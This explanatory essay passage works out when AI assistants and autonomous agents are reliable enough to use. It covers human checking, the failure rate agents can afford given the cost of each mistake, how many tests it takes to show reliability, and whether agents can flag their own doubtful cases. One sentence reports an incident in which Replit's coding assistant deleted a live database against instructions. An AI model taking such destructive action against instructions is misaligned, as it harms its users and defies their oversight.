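The answer depends mostly on whether someone checks the work. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, an assistant gets it right 90% of the time, and checking the result takes 10 minutes. If the checker catches every mistake and redoes the failed tasks by hand, the average time is 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 minutes. The assistant would save time even if it were right only 20% of the time. This is one reason programmers started using AI coding assistants long before those assistants were reliable.

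The number of errors left in finished work also depends on how well people check it. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong and people miss one mistake in five, 2% of the finished work is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that people often overlooked models' errors on difficult questions, where a more capable assistant is most useful.

An agent that works alone has no checker, so the cost of its mistakes decides how reliable it has to be. If it saves an hour per task and each mistake costs as much as L hours of work, it is worth using only if

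failure rate < 1/L

At 90% success, the agent saves time overall only if a mistake loses less than ten hours. If a mistake loses 1,000 hours, the agent must succeed more than 99.9% of the time, and at 100,000 hours, more than 99.999%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give the same range, 99.9% to 99.999%, for the accuracy at which unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Losses that large do occur. For example, the Princeton study lists an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

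Showing that an agent meets such a standard is also hard. By the 3/n rule, showing 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, whereas the Princeton study used 191 different tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore asks that published test results state whether they are meant to support supervised or unsupervised use.

Many companies would prefer something in between, where the agent handles most cases alone and passes the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the agent can tell which cases are doubtful. Suppose an agent is right on 90 of 100 tasks and hands over the 20 in which it has least confidence. If those 20 include 8 of its 10 mistakes, only 2 of the remaining 80 results are wrong, or 2.5%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 20 will include about 2 of the mistakes, and about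 10% of the remaining results will still be wrong. On GAIA, most of the models in the Princeton study could identify their own failures to some extent. On the airline tasks, where an agent can issue a refund by itself, most did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.
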